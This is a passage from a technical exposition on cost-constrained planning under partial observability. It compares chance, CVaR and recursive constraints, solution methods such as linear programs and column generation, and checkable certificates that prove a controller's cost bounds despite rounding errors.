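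A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a budget d. Occupancies cannot settle it, because they give only the average time in each pair and not how that time is spread over runs. The analyst has to keep account of the budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, do this with a table of violation probabilities q for each state x, remaining budget b and step h:

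q(x, b, h) = Σ P(x, x′) q(x′, b − w, h + 1)

Here w is the discounted cost of the present step. The table ends at a step after which the remaining discounted costs are negligible. At that step, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each discounted cost up. The computed probability can then be too high but never too low, so a controller whose cost is often just under the budget may fail the test even though it meets the limit.

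Lu and Yi assume an agent that sees the state, but their recursion requires only a Markov chain. The product chain is one, so the same table works for a fixed finite-state controller. With a budget of 1, charges in units of 0.01 and a tail allowance of 0.01, the number of unknowns for the machine grows from four to about 28,000. Each depends only on entries for the next step, so a computer can fill in the table in one backward pass. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) also adds a running cost to the state and turns a chance constraint into an expected-cost constraint, but it leaves the running cost unrounded, which makes the state space infinite.

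A designer may also care how bad the worst runs are, and limit the average cost of, say, the worst 5 percent. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) gives the standard definition for a random cost X and a share α of the runs:

CVaR(X) = the smallest value, over all numbers w, of w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α

For the controller with a 1 percent chance of a cost of 20 and α = 0.05, the formula is smallest at w = 0, where it gives 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. This matches the average cost of the worst 5 percent of runs, since one fifth of them cost 20 and the rest cost nothing. For any fixed w, the expectation in the formula is an ordinary expected cost on a product chain whose states also record the running total. Because CVaR is the smallest value of the formula over all w, finding one w that gives a value under the limit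 proves that the controller complies.

| Limit on | Value for a 1 percent chance of a cost of 20 | Unknowns for a fixed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 0.2 | One per pair |
| Probability of the costly failure | 1 percent | One per pair, with the run ending at a failure |
| Probability of a total above 10 | 1 percent | One per pair, remaining budget and step |
| Average of the worst 5 percent of runs | 4 | One per pair, running total and step, for each w tried |

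So linear equations can still settle all four limits, up to rounding of the budget, but the last two make the system much larger.

### Plans that sacrifice some of their runs

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over runs, so a planner can offset higher costs in some situations with lower costs in others. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a rover that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A brings more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks cause wheel damage at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected cost may not exceed 5. Before choosing, the rover observes the terrain, and this observation is correct with probability 0.8.

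If the observation indicates rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. If it indicates clear ground, the expected cost falls to 2. The two observations are equally likely, so a plan that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5, which equals the limit. This plan also earns the most reward, so the optimal policy sends the rover into tunnel A even after it has seen signs of rocks, though a safe tunnel is next to it. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

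The limit also makes plans inconsistent over time. A planner that replans after the bad observation, with the same limit of 5, would choose tunnel B. Changing the plan halfway can give a worse result than following one made with that change in mind. On a small abstract version of the problem, a planner that replanned at every step earned 6.12 on average, while a consistent plan earned 10.

As a remedy, Ho and colleagues impose the limit after every possible history instead of only at the start. The cost expected up to now plus the cost still to be expected must never exceed the original limit. Equivalently, the planner carries an allowance d, which starts at the limit and changes after each step to

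d′ = (d − expected cost of this step) / γ.

The division by γ converts the allowance to the scale of the next step, at which the discount starts anew.

The repairing controller, with its overall cost of 0.182, fails this stricter test. Its expected further cost is linear in the belief, so the values from the backward equations are enough to apply the test. After three consecutive silent steps, which happen in 55 percent of runs, the expected cost so far is 0.046 and the expected discounted cost still to come is 0.159. Their sum, 0.205, is just above the limit of 0.2. An alarm would have led to a repair and a lower expected cost, while silence leaves a small chance of a missed breakdown. This behavior is not self-destructive, so violating the recursive limit does not always mean that a plan is reckless.

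Under the recursive limits, standard dynamic programming works again, and if any policy meets the limits, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, grows a tree of possible histories and discards actions that would exceed the allowance. Any solution it returns meets every limit, but on some problems it may search forever. Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with several planners for ordinary constrained POMDPs, including Walraven and Spaan's. In the table, violations are the share of simulated runs in which the allowance became negative.

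| Problem | Limit | Violations, Walraven and Spaan | Reward, Walraven and Spaan | Violations, ARCS | Reward, ARCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small abstract cave | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Tiger | 3 | 75% | −1.69 | 0% | −5.75 |
| RockSample (4,4) | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 0% | 6.52 |
| RockSample (5,7) | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 0% | 11.77 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 0% | 6.61 |
| Tunnels | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 0% | 1.03 |

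The violations are frequent enough to show that the cave example is not a rare case. Ho and colleagues describe ARCS's rewards as generally competitive, which is generous, since it lost more than a third of the reward on three of the six problems. Some of that loss may come from the search, which had 300 seconds and scales less well than its rivals, rather than from the stricter limits.

Ho and colleagues' recursive rule gives every branch the same allowance, whatever the latest observation was. For agents that see the state, *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a larger allowance to next states with a higher expected future cost. Its update is d′ = V(x′) + (d − Q)/γ, where V(x′) is the further cost expected from the next state x′ and Q is the cost expected before x′ was known. The average allowance over the next states is the same under both rules, and the rules coincide if nothing is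 random.

### Mixing two controllers at random

In the opening example, with its limit of 0.5, the quick controller has an expected reward of 7.863 and a cost of 0.173. The patient controller earns 8.106 but breaks the limit with a cost of 1.091. Suppose that the operator draws one of the two at random before starting the machine and keeps it for the whole run. If p is the probability of drawing the patient controller, the expected cost is

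0.173 (1 − p) + 1.091 p,

which reaches 0.5 at p = 0.356. The expected reward is then 7.950. The mixture meets the limit and earns more than the quick controller, although one of its two parts is inadmissible.

This works because the random draw averages total cost and total reward with the same weights. The mixture is itself a finite-state controller with five nodes and a random starting node, so the same linear equations apply to it. Drawing again at every step would produce a different controller, whose cost and reward need not lie on the straight line between those of the two original controllers.

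Poupart and colleagues note that in a constrained POMDP all optimal policies may be random. Whether randomness is acceptable depends on what a run represents. If each run is a machine in a factory, the owner may care only about the average over many machines. But in 36 percent of runs, the mixture uses a controller whose expected cost is more than twice the limit, and everyone can know this once the controller is drawn. Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes*, point out that doctors are generally not allowed to choose treatments for identical patients at random. In their experiments, banning randomness had little effect on the reward in most problems with a fixed number of steps, but greatly increased the computing time. In problems without a fixed end, deterministic policies tended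 to earn less reward, and the extra computing time was negligible.

### Finding a controller is harder than checking one

Checking a given controller takes polynomial time, but Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy has an expected reward above a given threshold. Fixing the number of steps makes the problem decidable but still PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder than NP-complete. Vlassis, Littman and Barber proved that finding the best controller with a fixed number of nodes is NP-hard for randomized controllers too. For chance constraints, Lu and Yi assume that a suitable planner exists and do not claim that it runs in polynomial time.

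Such results concern the exact optimum in the worst case. A designer who wants a good controller within the limit can use any search method, even one with no guarantees, and check the result with the linear equations. Because the guarantee depends only on this check, a poor search may take longer or find a controller that earns less reward, but an inadmissible controller will still fail.

### A linear program over a finite set of beliefs

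Poupart and colleagues built their method around such a check. They start from the fact that a POMDP becomes an ordinary Markov decision process if its beliefs serve as states. For a process with finitely many states, the best policy under a cost limit follows from a linear program, that is, a linear objective with linear constraints. Its unknowns y(b, a) are the occupancies of belief b together with action a:

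maximize Σ y(b, a) R(b, a)

subject to Σₐ y(b′, a) = δ(b′, b₀) + γ Σ y(b, a) Pr(b′ | b, a) for every belief b′,

Σ y(b, a) C(b, a) ≤ c, and y(b, a) ≥ 0.

R and C are the expected reward and cost of a step, c is the limit, and δ(b′, b₀) is 1 when b′ is the starting belief b₀ and 0 otherwise. The first constraint is the forward equation from the previous section, except that solving the program now determines the actions. In each belief b, the policy takes action a with probability proportional to y(b, a).

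The agent can usually reach infinitely many beliefs, which would make the program infinite too. Poupart and colleagues therefore keep a finite set that includes every belief in which the state is certain, and write any other belief as a weighted average of those in the set. In the opening example, the first alarm raises the probability of a breakdown to 31 percent. If the set contains only 0, 50 and 100 percent, the weights are 0.62 for 50 percent and 0.38 for 0. A small auxiliary linear program finds the weights, with an objective that favors nearby beliefs.

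The solution is a finite-state controller with one node for each belief in the set. When an observation leads to a belief outside the set, the controller picks its next node at random, using the weights as probabilities. After that first alarm, it would move to the 50 percent node with probability 0.62 and otherwise continue as if the machine certainly worked.

The program is too optimistic because it treats such a draw as information about the machine. After a move to the 50 percent node, it calculates as if the machine had a 50 percent chance of being broken, and after a move to the other node, as if the machine were sure to work. In reality the draw is unrelated to the machine's condition, and the chance that the machine is broken is 31 percent in both cases. Poupart and colleagues prove that, as a result, the program's reward is an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the limit.

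The approximate program can underestimate or overestimate a policy's cost. Let the cost of every step be the negative of its reward, and suppose the program finds a suboptimal policy with a computed reward of 10 and a computed cost of −10, exactly at the limit. The policy's true reward is lower, say 9, so its true cost is −9, which exceeds the limit. If the cost equals the reward instead, and the computed cost is again at the limit, the same overestimate of the reward leaves the true cost below the limit. A policy from the approximate program may therefore be inadmissible even though the program includes the limit as a constraint.

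The method therefore evaluates each controller exactly with the forward equations. If the exact cost is above the true limit, the method solves the program again with an artificially lower limit, using binary search to bring the exact cost to the true limit. Poupart and colleagues do not prove that the exact cost always falls when the artificial limit does, so the search could in principle go wrong. That would waste time or reduce reward, but it would not compromise safety, because the last step is always an exact evaluation.

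The method can also improve its set of beliefs by adding reachable beliefs that are far from the current set. It repeats the procedure until the controller's exact reward is close enough to the upper bound. According to an informal proof, the gap between the two becomes as small as the designer wants, given enough time.

Poupart and colleagues tested the method on nine problems with up to 1,945 states, using a time limit of about 1,000 seconds. They compared it with constrained point-based value iteration, which Kim and colleagues published in 2011, and estimated that earlier method's rewards and costs from 1,000 simulated runs.

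| Problem | States | Limit | Cost | Reward | Upper bound on reward | Rival's simulated cost | Rival's simulated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toy | 3 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.951 ± 0.007 | 0.951 ± 0.007 |
| qcd | 3 | 0.2 | 0.200 | −0.427 | −0.427 | 0.203 ± 0.008 | −0.402 ± 0.032 |
| ncity | 1,945 | 0.2 | 0.200 | −2.51 | −2.51 | 0.198 ± 0.012 | −2.81 ± 0.07 |
| query.s3 | 27 | 53 | 52.0 | 543 | 551 | none found | none found |
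| query.s4 | 81 | 60 | 51.6 | 547 | 607 | none found | none found |
| iff | 104 | 4 | 3.99 | 2.87 | 9.93 | 4.01 ± 0.13 | −5.03 ± 0.97 |
| tiger-grid | 36 | 18 | 17.8 | 0.000 | 2.49 | none found | none found |
| machine | 256 | 9 | 7.73 | 58.9 | 65.0 | none found | none found |
| milos-aaai97 | 20 | 10 | 9.85 | 45.2 | 52.9 | none found | none found |

On five problems, the rival method found no admissible policy in time. On the other four, the limit lies within the margin of error of the simulated cost, so the simulation doesn't settle whether the policy meets it. On qcd, for example, a simulated cost of 0.203 ± 0.008 is compatible with a true cost of 0.2 or 0.21. The rival method's reward on qcd also appears to exceed the upper bound for admissible policies, which could mean that its policy violates the cost limit or could be simulation noise.

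The linear program reached its upper bound on toy, qcd and ncity, so those controllers are optimal to the printed precision. On iff, it reached only 2.87 against an upper bound of 9.93, so a much better controller may exist. Poupart and colleagues solved the evaluation equations by iteration to only three significant digits, so a cost of 0.200 ± 0.001 does not strictly prove that a controller meets a limit of 0.2. A few more iterations would narrow that margin.

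Helmeczi and colleagues list the rival as guaranteeing a policy within the limit, but Walraven and Spaan say it does not, and leave it out of their experiments partly for that reason. Helmeczi and colleagues also caution that many methods meet the limit only once they have converged, and that in practice people stop them early.

### Building a mixture one controller at a time

Column generation, which Yost and Washburn applied to these problems in 2000, searches for a random mixture of policies using a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of drawing each policy. Each policy's expected reward and expected cost form one column of the program. There are far too many policies to list, so the method starts with the policy that has the lowest expected cost and adds others only as they become useful.

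The quick and patient controllers illustrate one round of the method. Going from one to the other raises the reward by 0.243 and the cost by 0.918, so at the best mixture a unit of cost is worth 0.243 / 0.918, or 0.265 units of reward. The method then searches for a policy that maximizes reward minus 0.265 times cost, which is an ordinary POMDP problem with no cost limit. Both existing controllers score 7.817 on this objective. A policy with a higher score can improve the mixture, so the method adds it and recalculates how much reward a unit of cost is worth. If no policy scores higher, the current mixture is optimal, with a reward of 7.950.

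The program thus uses the limit to determine the exchange rate between reward and cost. With one agent and one cost limit, the final mixture needs at most two policies.

Solving the POMDP without the cost limit exactly in each round is usually too slow. Walraven and Spaan solve it approximately, within a time limit that grows as the search proceeds, and convert each result into a finite-state controller with separate nodes for each time step. The conversion can change the policy slightly, but they evaluate the resulting controller exactly, working backwards from the last step with one value per node and state. The expected cost of every mixture produced during the search is therefore known exactly, and it is within the limit provided that the lowest-cost starting policy meets it. Helmeczi and colleagues nevertheless list the method among those without such a guarantee, which is hard to reconcile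 with the algorithm.

Walraven and Spaan compared their column generation method with a version of Poupart and colleagues' linear program adapted to a fixed number of steps. In five navigation problems, a robot earned 1,000 for reaching a goal within ten steps, with a limit on the expected number of moves. Both methods found optimal solutions on the two smallest problems. On the largest, a hallway with a limit of four moves, column generation earned 240 and the linear program 89, though the upper bound on the optimum was 342.

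The method also handles several agents with a common budget by solving a separate POMDP for each agent at the same exchange rate. In one test, six bridges shared a repair budget of 572.34 over 24 steps. The plan had an expected cost of exactly 572.34, but spending in simulated runs had a standard deviation of 82. An authority that must never overspend would need a chance constraint or a lower limit.

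### A safety margin for learned policies

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, from October 2026, deals with agents that must learn in an unknown environment. Without the model's probabilities, nobody can solve the evaluation equations exactly, so a proven safety margin takes the place of Poupart and colleagues' binary search. The policy sees only a window with the last l actions and l + 1 observations. The theory assumes that each new action and observation reduces the influence of older history on the belief by at least a fraction κ. Under this assumption, treating windows as states changes any expected reward or cost by at most

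2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

If the designer lowers the limit by this amount, every policy that meets the lower limit in the window model also meets the original limit in the real environment.

The margin can be large even when the window is long. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, a window of eleven actions gives a margin of 0.098, about half of the machine's limit of 0.2. With only two actions and two observations, there are more than eight million windows of that length. If the model were known, each window could serve as a controller node, and exact evaluation would make the margin unnecessary.

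The learning algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the penalty per unit of cost, which it raises whenever the estimated cost is above the limit. Its proven bounds apply to the average over all rounds of training and account for error in the cost estimates. The final policy may exceed the limit even if the average meets it. To rely on the average, a designer can store the policies from all rounds and draw one at random before each run, but this is another mixture in which some policies may exceed the limit on their own.

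## Checking the computation: rounding errors and independently checkable proofs

Poupart and colleagues rely on a final evaluation to catch controllers that break the cost limit, so an error in that evaluation could let such a controller be deployed. The machine example has only four pairs, so anyone can redo the elimination with fractions and confirm the result, 819/4505. A product chain with a hundred thousand pairs needs software, which can return a wrong number without warning.

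### How a calculated cost can be wrong

Most programs store numbers in binary floating-point form, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The machine's breakdown probability of 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a computer rounds it before calculating anything. One rounding error is harmless, but the errors can add up. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, recalls an American Patriot missile battery that multiplied its clock count by a rounded 1/10. After 100 hours of operation, it misjudged an incoming missile's position by more than half a kilometre, and 28 people died.

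Rounding can also reverse a verdict. Hartmanns describes a small Markov chain that reaches its target with probability 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, so the requirement "at most 1/2" is false. The nearest floating-point number to this probability is 0.5. PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers, programs that build a chain from a model description and compute such probabilities. Both accepted the requirement in their default settings, and Storm accepted it even with an option for "sound" algorithms. Both gave the right answer only when set to use a more careful method, such as exact fractions. An excess of 10⁻¹⁸ hardly matters in itself, but a tiny difference can matter a great deal elsewhere. For example, a random walk behaves very differently in the long run once forward and backward steps are no longer equally likely.

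A second error comes from stopping too early. Solvers that use repeated substitution often stop when a round changes the values by less than some threshold. If they start from 0, the values approach the true cost from below, so stopping early underestimates the controller's cost. On the machine, a threshold of 0.001 ends the iteration at about 0.173, when the true cost is 0.182. With a limit of 0.18, the controller would wrongly pass. For a discount factor γ, the error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the last change, which is 9 times for γ = 0.9 and 99 times for γ = 0.99.

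Without a discount, no such bound exists. Suppose that at each step a device fails with probability one in ten million and retires safely with the same probability, so it fails in half of all runs. The first round of substitution raises the computed failure probability from 0 to 0.0000001. If the solver stops when the change is below one in a million, it stops there. With the same threshold on the relative change, it stops at 8.3 percent. Model checkers used such stopping rules for about a decade, until Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that the rules don't guarantee that the result is close to the true probability.

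For the same reason, the three significant digits in the evaluations by Poupart and colleagues may not all be correct. If that setting only limited the change between rounds, the true error on their problem qcd, which has a discount factor of 0.95, could be 19 times the printed 0.001.

Algorithms and software can also contain ordinary mistakes. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a published algorithm, designed to avoid the stopping problem, whose pseudocode has an omission that shows up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. It also reports that one model checker's routine for expected rewards never converges on some inputs. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) also mentions errors in outside software, such as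 commercial solvers for linear programs. The method of Poupart and colleagues uses one of these solvers, CPLEX, but only to find controllers, so the final evaluation doesn't depend on it.

### A bound that anyone can check

Proving the solver free of all these errors is hard. It is much easier to have the solver hand over some numbers that prove its answer, and to check those. For an upper bound on a discounted cost, one number per pair is enough. If a vector x satisfies

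c + γPx ≤ x in every entry,

then no entry of x lies below the true cost from that pair. Such a vector is a certificate, that is, data from which a simple independent check can confirm a bound.

For the repairing controller, take 0.19 for (working, Run), 1.37 for (broken, Run) and 0.17 for both repair pairs. The left side for (working, Run) is

0.9 × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.02 × 1.37 + 0.09 × 0.17 + 0.08 × 0.17) = 0.9 × 0.2102 = 0.18918,

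and the other entries take even less work:

| Pair | x | c + γPx |
|---|---|---|
| (working, Run) | 0.19 | 0.18918 |
| (broken, Run) | 1.37 | 1.369 |
| (working or broken, Repair) | 0.17 | 0.1692 |

Each number on the right is at most the number to its left. The expected cost from the start is therefore at most 0.19, so the controller meets the limit of 0.2. This conclusion holds even if the vector came from a buggy program or a lucky guess.

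The proof is the earlier one for uniqueness with an inequality in place of an equation. Subtracting the inequality for x from V = c + γPV leaves V − x ≤ γP(V − x), so the largest entry m of V − x satisfies m ≤ γm. It therefore cannot be positive, and V never exceeds x. (On an infinite state space, a function of the state with a similar property takes the place of the vector; the literature calls it a supermartingale certificate.)

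A vector can fail the check even when all its entries are above the true costs. The values 0.182, 1.362 and 0.17, in the same order, are all correct upper bounds, but the first row gives 0.1832, which is more than 0.182. So when a vector fails the check, the controller may still meet its limit, but that vector doesn't prove it.

With a discount, an approximate solution is easy to correct. The correction is the largest amount by which an entry of c + γPx exceeds the matching entry of x, divided by 1 − γ, and it is added to every entry of x. If a solver returns the machine's costs to two decimals, as 0.18, 1.36 and 0.16, the largest excess is 0.0002, in the repair rows, and dividing by 0.1 gives a correction of 0.002. The corrected vector is 0.182, 1.362 and 0.162, which passes the check, with equality in the repair rows. An approximate solution can therefore yield a rigorous proof, as long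 as the cost is some distance below the limit.

The binary search of Poupart and colleagues pushes the cost up to the limit, leaving no distance between them. If the true cost equals the limit exactly, a certificate has to match the exact solution at every pair the chain can reach. A target of 0.199 instead of 0.2 would avoid this requirement and lose very little reward.

Lower bounds use the reversed inequality. If x ≤ c + γPx in every entry, then no entry of x exceeds the true cost. The two-decimal values 0.18, 1.36 and 0.16 satisfy this inequality without correction, so the machine's cost lies between 0.18 and 0.182. A designer needs lower bounds to guarantee a minimum reward or to prove that a controller exceeds its cost limit.

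### Why some bounds also need a ranking function

Without a discount, upper and lower bounds can no longer be checked in the same way. Chatterjee and colleagues study this undiscounted case, for both the probability of reaching a target and totals collected along the way. For probabilities, the upper-bound check needs nothing extra, because any nonnegative vector that passes it is at least as large in every entry as the smallest nonnegative solution, which gives the true probabilities.

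The reversed inequality can prove nonsense, because it also admits the false solutions that the equations have without a discount. For the operator who shuts the machine down at the first alarm, with x and z again the probabilities of ever running a broken machine from (working, Run) and from Off, the conditions for a lower bound are

x ≤ 0.81 x + 0.02 + 0.17 z and z ≤ z.

Setting both to 1 satisfies them, although the true value of x is 0.105.

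Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out with a ranking function r, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. The target has rank 0, and every other state's rank must be at least one higher than the lowest rank among its possible next states. A state with a finite rank therefore has some path to the target. Off would need a rank at least one higher than its own, so its rank must be infinity. The certificate may assign a positive probability only to states with finite rank, so z must be 0. The remaining condition is x ≤ 0.81 x + 0.02, which x = 0.105 with rank 1 satisfies, since the right side is 0.10505. For the upper bound, x = 0.106 and z = 0 pass without ranks.

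For expected totals, what an upper bound requires depends on how runs that never reach the target are counted. One convention gives them an infinite total, which suits questions such as how long a repair takes. An upper bound then needs a ranking function to show that the target can be reached wherever the claimed total is finite. The other convention counts whatever the run has accumulated, which suits most cost limits. The plain inequality is then enough for an upper bound.

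A discounted cost fits either convention if we treat the discount as a chance of ending after each step. Every pair of the machine can then reach the end in one step, so every pair has rank 1 and the ranking function adds no information. Chatterjee and colleagues also cover decision processes in which the actions have not yet been chosen. Some bounds for these processes also need evidence of a suitable policy, which is unnecessary for a fixed controller.

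### From a fast solver to an exact certificate

The exact solution satisfies the inequality in both directions, so a solver that works with fractions also produces a certificate. But the fractions can grow very long. Four equations for the machine already give a denominator of 4505. Hartmanns considered exact methods usable only on relatively small models, and most tools therefore use floating-point iteration.

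Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule of repeated substitution. It runs one sequence from values that are certainly too low and another from values that are certainly too high, and stops when the two are close together. For the machine's cost, these starting values are 0 and 10. In exact arithmetic, every vector in the upper sequence is a certificate, because the first one passes the check and each substitution produces another that passes. After 60 rounds, the upper sequence's entry for (working, Run) drops below 0.2, and the designer could stop there.

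If the limit still lies between the two sequences when the computation stops, the correct verdict is "unknown". In 2021, Hartmanns found no sign that the model checkers PRISM, Storm or mcsta distinguished this case. Computing a correct answer can also be slow. For the device that fails in half of its runs, it takes about 69 million rounds to bring the two sequences within one in a million of each other.

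Floating-point arithmetic spoils the certificates near the end of the iteration. By then a round changes the values by less than the rounding error, and an entry that should fall may rise in its last digit. The vector then fails an exact check even if it is very close to the truth. Chatterjee and colleagues use two remedies:

- Safe rounding always rounds the upper sequence up and the lower sequence down. Modern processors support this directly. The bounds stay correct, but the sequences may converge more slowly or stop short of each other.
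- Smoothing mixes each new vector with the previous one. If F(x) stands for c + γPx, the next vector is θx + (1 − θ)F(x), with θ between 0 and 1. The sequence then eventually moves strictly in one direction, which leaves some room for rounding errors. A vector passes the check for the smoothed step exactly when it passes the original one, since θx + (1 − θ)F(x) ≤ x simplifies to F(x) ≤ x.

The final check uses exact fractions, so a rounding error in the search can only make a certificate fail.

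Chatterjee and colleagues built this into Storm and tested it on 447 benchmark instances, with 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. Plain interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. The best floating-point variant combined safe rounding with slight smoothing (θ = 0.05). Together, this variant and an exact method solved and certified 396 instances, about 89 percent. Each succeeded on many instances where the other failed, so exact arithmetic turned out to be more practical than people tend to assume.

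Producing a certificate typically at most doubled the running time of the exact method and multiplied that of interval iteration by 1.5 to 4. It usually took less than a minute for models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually ran out of time above ten million. A ten-node controller in an environment with 10,000 states has 100,000 node-state pairs, which is within the feasible range. The plant with twenty machines and a ten-node controller has more than ten million pairs and is probably too large. These are estimates, because the benchmarks are general decision processes and chains, and a model's structure affects the running time as much as its size.

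### What a verified checker leaves open

The program that checks certificates could have a bug, so Chatterjee and colleagues proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every logical step of a proof. They first proved that valid certificates imply the claimed bounds, then generated the checker from the verified definitions. The formal proof exposed a gap in their paper argument for one type of bound, and certificates that failed the check helped them find bugs in their additions to Storm.

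The verified checker takes a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds on models with up to a million. Much of that time is spent reading the files. Adding the checker roughly doubles the total running time.

The check does not cover the translation from the model description to the chain, or the code that writes and reads the files. The inequality compares x with a given matrix P, so if P is wrong, the check proves a bound for a different machine. Suppose the real alarm reports the machine's condition before each step, but the translation builds P as if it reported afterwards. The vector with 0.19 still passes, because the checker compares it with the incorrect P. Under the real timing, the controller's expected cost is 0.742, almost four times the limit.

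For finite-state controllers, part of this gap looks easy to close. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* that a product of a model and an automaton needs no certificate of its own, since its transitions can be checked state by state. A product of a POMDP and a controller can be checked the same way. The checker could take the tables for the environment and the controller as separate inputs, and compute each row of P from the formula while it tests the inequality. People would then have to compare only those tables with what they meant to write. Checking the arithmetic cannot show whether the probabilities in the tables fit the real machine.

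Kohlen and colleagues verified the solver instead of a checker. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that interval iteration gives correct bounds, and extended the proof to fast floating-point code with safe rounding. On 49 benchmark instances with one million to 100 million states, this code was about as fast as unverified programs, and every run finished within ten minutes. These models are much larger than those for which certificates are practical today. The times exclude building and preprocessing the model. Those steps remain unverified, as does the conversion of the model's fractions into floating-point bounds. The proof guarantees that the bounds are correct, but not that they come close together, which was only observed in the tests.

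The verified code computes only probabilities of reaching a target, but an expected discounted cost can be converted into such a probability. If the process ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the chance that its last step was spent running a broken machine is one tenth of the expected discounted cost, or 1.8 percent, and the cost limit of 0.2 becomes a probability limit of 2 percent. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had already verified programs for discounted values, but according to Kohlen and colleagues, those programs' infinite-precision arithmetic was too slow to compete. Others are extending the same kind of proof to more methods, including one for chains with rewards in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026).

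Developers need a new proof for every improvement to a verified solver, but they can change an unverified solver freely if a separate checker examines its certificates. A designer with a moderately sized chain will probably prefer the certificate, which a customer or regulator can check without running the original software.

### Several limits at once

A controller with one reward and five cost limits would need six vectors of the kind above. The occupancies offer a shorter proof. If a vector y satisfies μ + γPᵀy ≤ y in every entry, where μ is the starting distribution, then y lies above the true occupancies. With the inequality reversed, it lies below them. Both vectors in this table pass:

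| Pair | Lower vector | True occupancy | Upper vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (working, Run) | 8.2 | 8.282 | 8.5 |
| (broken, Run) | 0.18 | 0.182 | 0.19 |
| (working, Repair) | 0.80 | 0.809 | 0.84 |
| (broken, Repair) | 0.72 | 0.727 | 0.75 |

The lower vector proves a reward of at least 8.2. The upper vector proves that running a broken machine costs at most 0.19. It also proves that, at two spare parts per repair, consumption is at most 2 × (0.84 + 0.75) = 3.18. Checking a limit added later takes only another weighted sum, provided that its costs are nonnegative and use the same discount factor.

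Vectors like these are a kind of Farkas certificate. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019) introduced Farkas certificates in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, for single limits on the probability of reaching a target. The certificates are named after Farkas' lemma, which states that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when a related system has one. A solution to the related system is therefore a short proof that the original has none.

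Baier and colleagues certify several probability requirements together, for example that a server answers every request with probability above 0.9 and fails with probability below 0.01. The requirements can include rules about the order of events. In a fixed chain, each requirement can be checked separately. If the policy has not yet been chosen, a joint certificate is necessary because one policy has to meet all of the requirements. The certificate's vector y then contains the expected number of times that a policy that meets them all takes each action in each state.

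A different certificate proves that no policy meets all the requirements. It consists of a weight for each requirement and a vector that gives an upper bound on the weighted sum of the probabilities any policy can achieve. If this bound is below the weighted sum of the required probabilities, every policy must violate at least one requirement. The weights set how much of one requirement can be traded for another, much as in column generation. The certificates of Baier and colleagues assume an agent that sees the state, but they are useful for constrained POMDPs too. If such an agent cannot meet all the limits, no finite-memory controller with less information can, so the designer can stop searching. Their method handles probabilities and not discounted costs, but the conversion of discounting into a chance of ending applies here as well.

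Certification at most doubled the running time on many of the 165 instances that Baier and colleagues tested, though a few took much longer. The certificates grow in proportion to the model's size, but exponentially with the number of requirements. For a single probability limit, the fixed-point certificates of Chatterjee and colleagues were faster to compute.

Farkas certificates can also help explain a failure, since the entries above zero mark a part of the system that breaks the limit on its own. Suppose the machine's cost limit were 0.05. The vector with 0.08 for (working, Run), 1.21 for (broken, Run) and 0 for both repair pairs passes the lower check, so the cost is at least 0.08. Because both repair entries are 0, the breakdowns that the alarm misses before the first repair are enough to exceed the limit, and no change to what happens after a repair would bring the cost under it.

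## When the model of the environment may be wrong

The repairing controller's expected cost of 0.182 is exact for a machine that breaks with probability 0.1 per step. Somebody had to estimate that probability, and the estimate may be off. If we leave it open as an unknown b and solve the same four equations again, the expected cost becomes a formula:

cost(b) = 819 b / (410 + 405 b)

At b = 0.1 this gives 0.182 again. At b = 0.15 it gives 0.261, well over the limit of 0.2. The controller reaches its limit at b = 1/9, about 0.111, so if the model underestimates the break probability by little more than one percentage point, the verdict is wrong for the real machine. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, stress that a formal guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. They consider the match between the model and the earlier engineering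 assumptions the most significant barrier to certification.

A more useful guarantee would hold for every model in a set likely to contain the real machine. The controller's robust value is its worst expected value over that set. For a cost, this is the highest expected cost under any model in the set.

### How far an error can move the cost

There is a general bound that needs almost no information about the machine. Suppose that each row of the true transition matrix P′ differs from the matching row of P by at most ε in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Changing the break probability from 0.1 to 0.15 moves 0.05 of probability from "working" to "broken", so ε = 0.05. Let V and V′ be the expected costs under P and P′. Subtracting their backward equations gives

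V′ − V = γP′(V′ − V) + γ(P′ − P)V.

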